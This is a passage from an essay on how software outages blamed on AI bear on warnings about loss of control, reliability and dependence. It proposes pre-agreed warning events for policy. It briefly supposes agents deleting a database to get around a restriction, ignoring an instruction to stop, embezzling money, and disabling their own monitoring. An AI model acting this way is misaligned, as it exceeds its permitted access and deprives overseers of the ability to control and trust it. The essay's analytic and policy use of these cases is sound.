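The leap-year bug is about equally likely whether or not future AI systems will resist human control, so a report of it barely changes the odds of that danger, even if the attribution is perfect. On loss of control, the objection is right about most of the outages in the public record. The renewal bug and the changed word at sketch.dev are evidence about reliability, and if we lose track of such cases, we lose little warning of anything else.

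This argument is less convincing for agents that act on live systems. An agent that deletes a database because it misread a request causes the same outage as one that deletes it to get around a restriction, and only the session log might show which happened. The public information about Kiro suggests that it had too much access and chose a bad repair, which is mainly a warning about reliability and permissions. If the log showed that Kiro had ignored an instruction to stop, the same outage would be a quite different warning. Attribution therefore matters most in the rarest and most serious cases, which may at first look like ordinary faults.

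Some failures would be easier to recognise. An AI employee that embezzled money would leave a victim and a bank record, and few people would call the theft a glitch. If the first misaligned systems behave like that, the public may get clear warnings even while most outages stay unexplained.

Dependence, by contrast, concerns how well people can cope after something fails. Breck-McKye (2026), in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level*, argues that the year's software failures share a pattern in which engineers assemble complicated systems from parts that nobody fully understands. Breck-McKye traces this to the spread of cloud computing and free software libraries about ten years ago, and calls AI both a cause and a symptom. If that is right, an outage in entirely human-written code can still be a warning about what happens when engineers stop reading the code they run.

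How the repair went is useful for judging dependence on AI. Ana could probably fix the renewal line in 20 minutes because she has read it. If an agent had written the whole billing system and nobody had read it, the shop might need the agent to find the fault, and couldn't repair it if the agent's provider were down. A postmortem could record whether the engineers understood the code and could have repaired it without AI, even if nobody established who or what wrote the faulty line.

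Governments and companies could also decide in advance which events should count as warnings. A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests negotiating agreements to treat a particular event as a tipping point, which would save time while the policy window is open. But if an agreement specified only "a major outage caused by AI", people would still have to argue about the cause when an outage happened. For a warning about reliability, the agreement could specify a failure rate, measured across many companies. For a warning about control, it could specify an action by an agent, such as disabling its own monitoring, and require companies to keep the logs that would show it.
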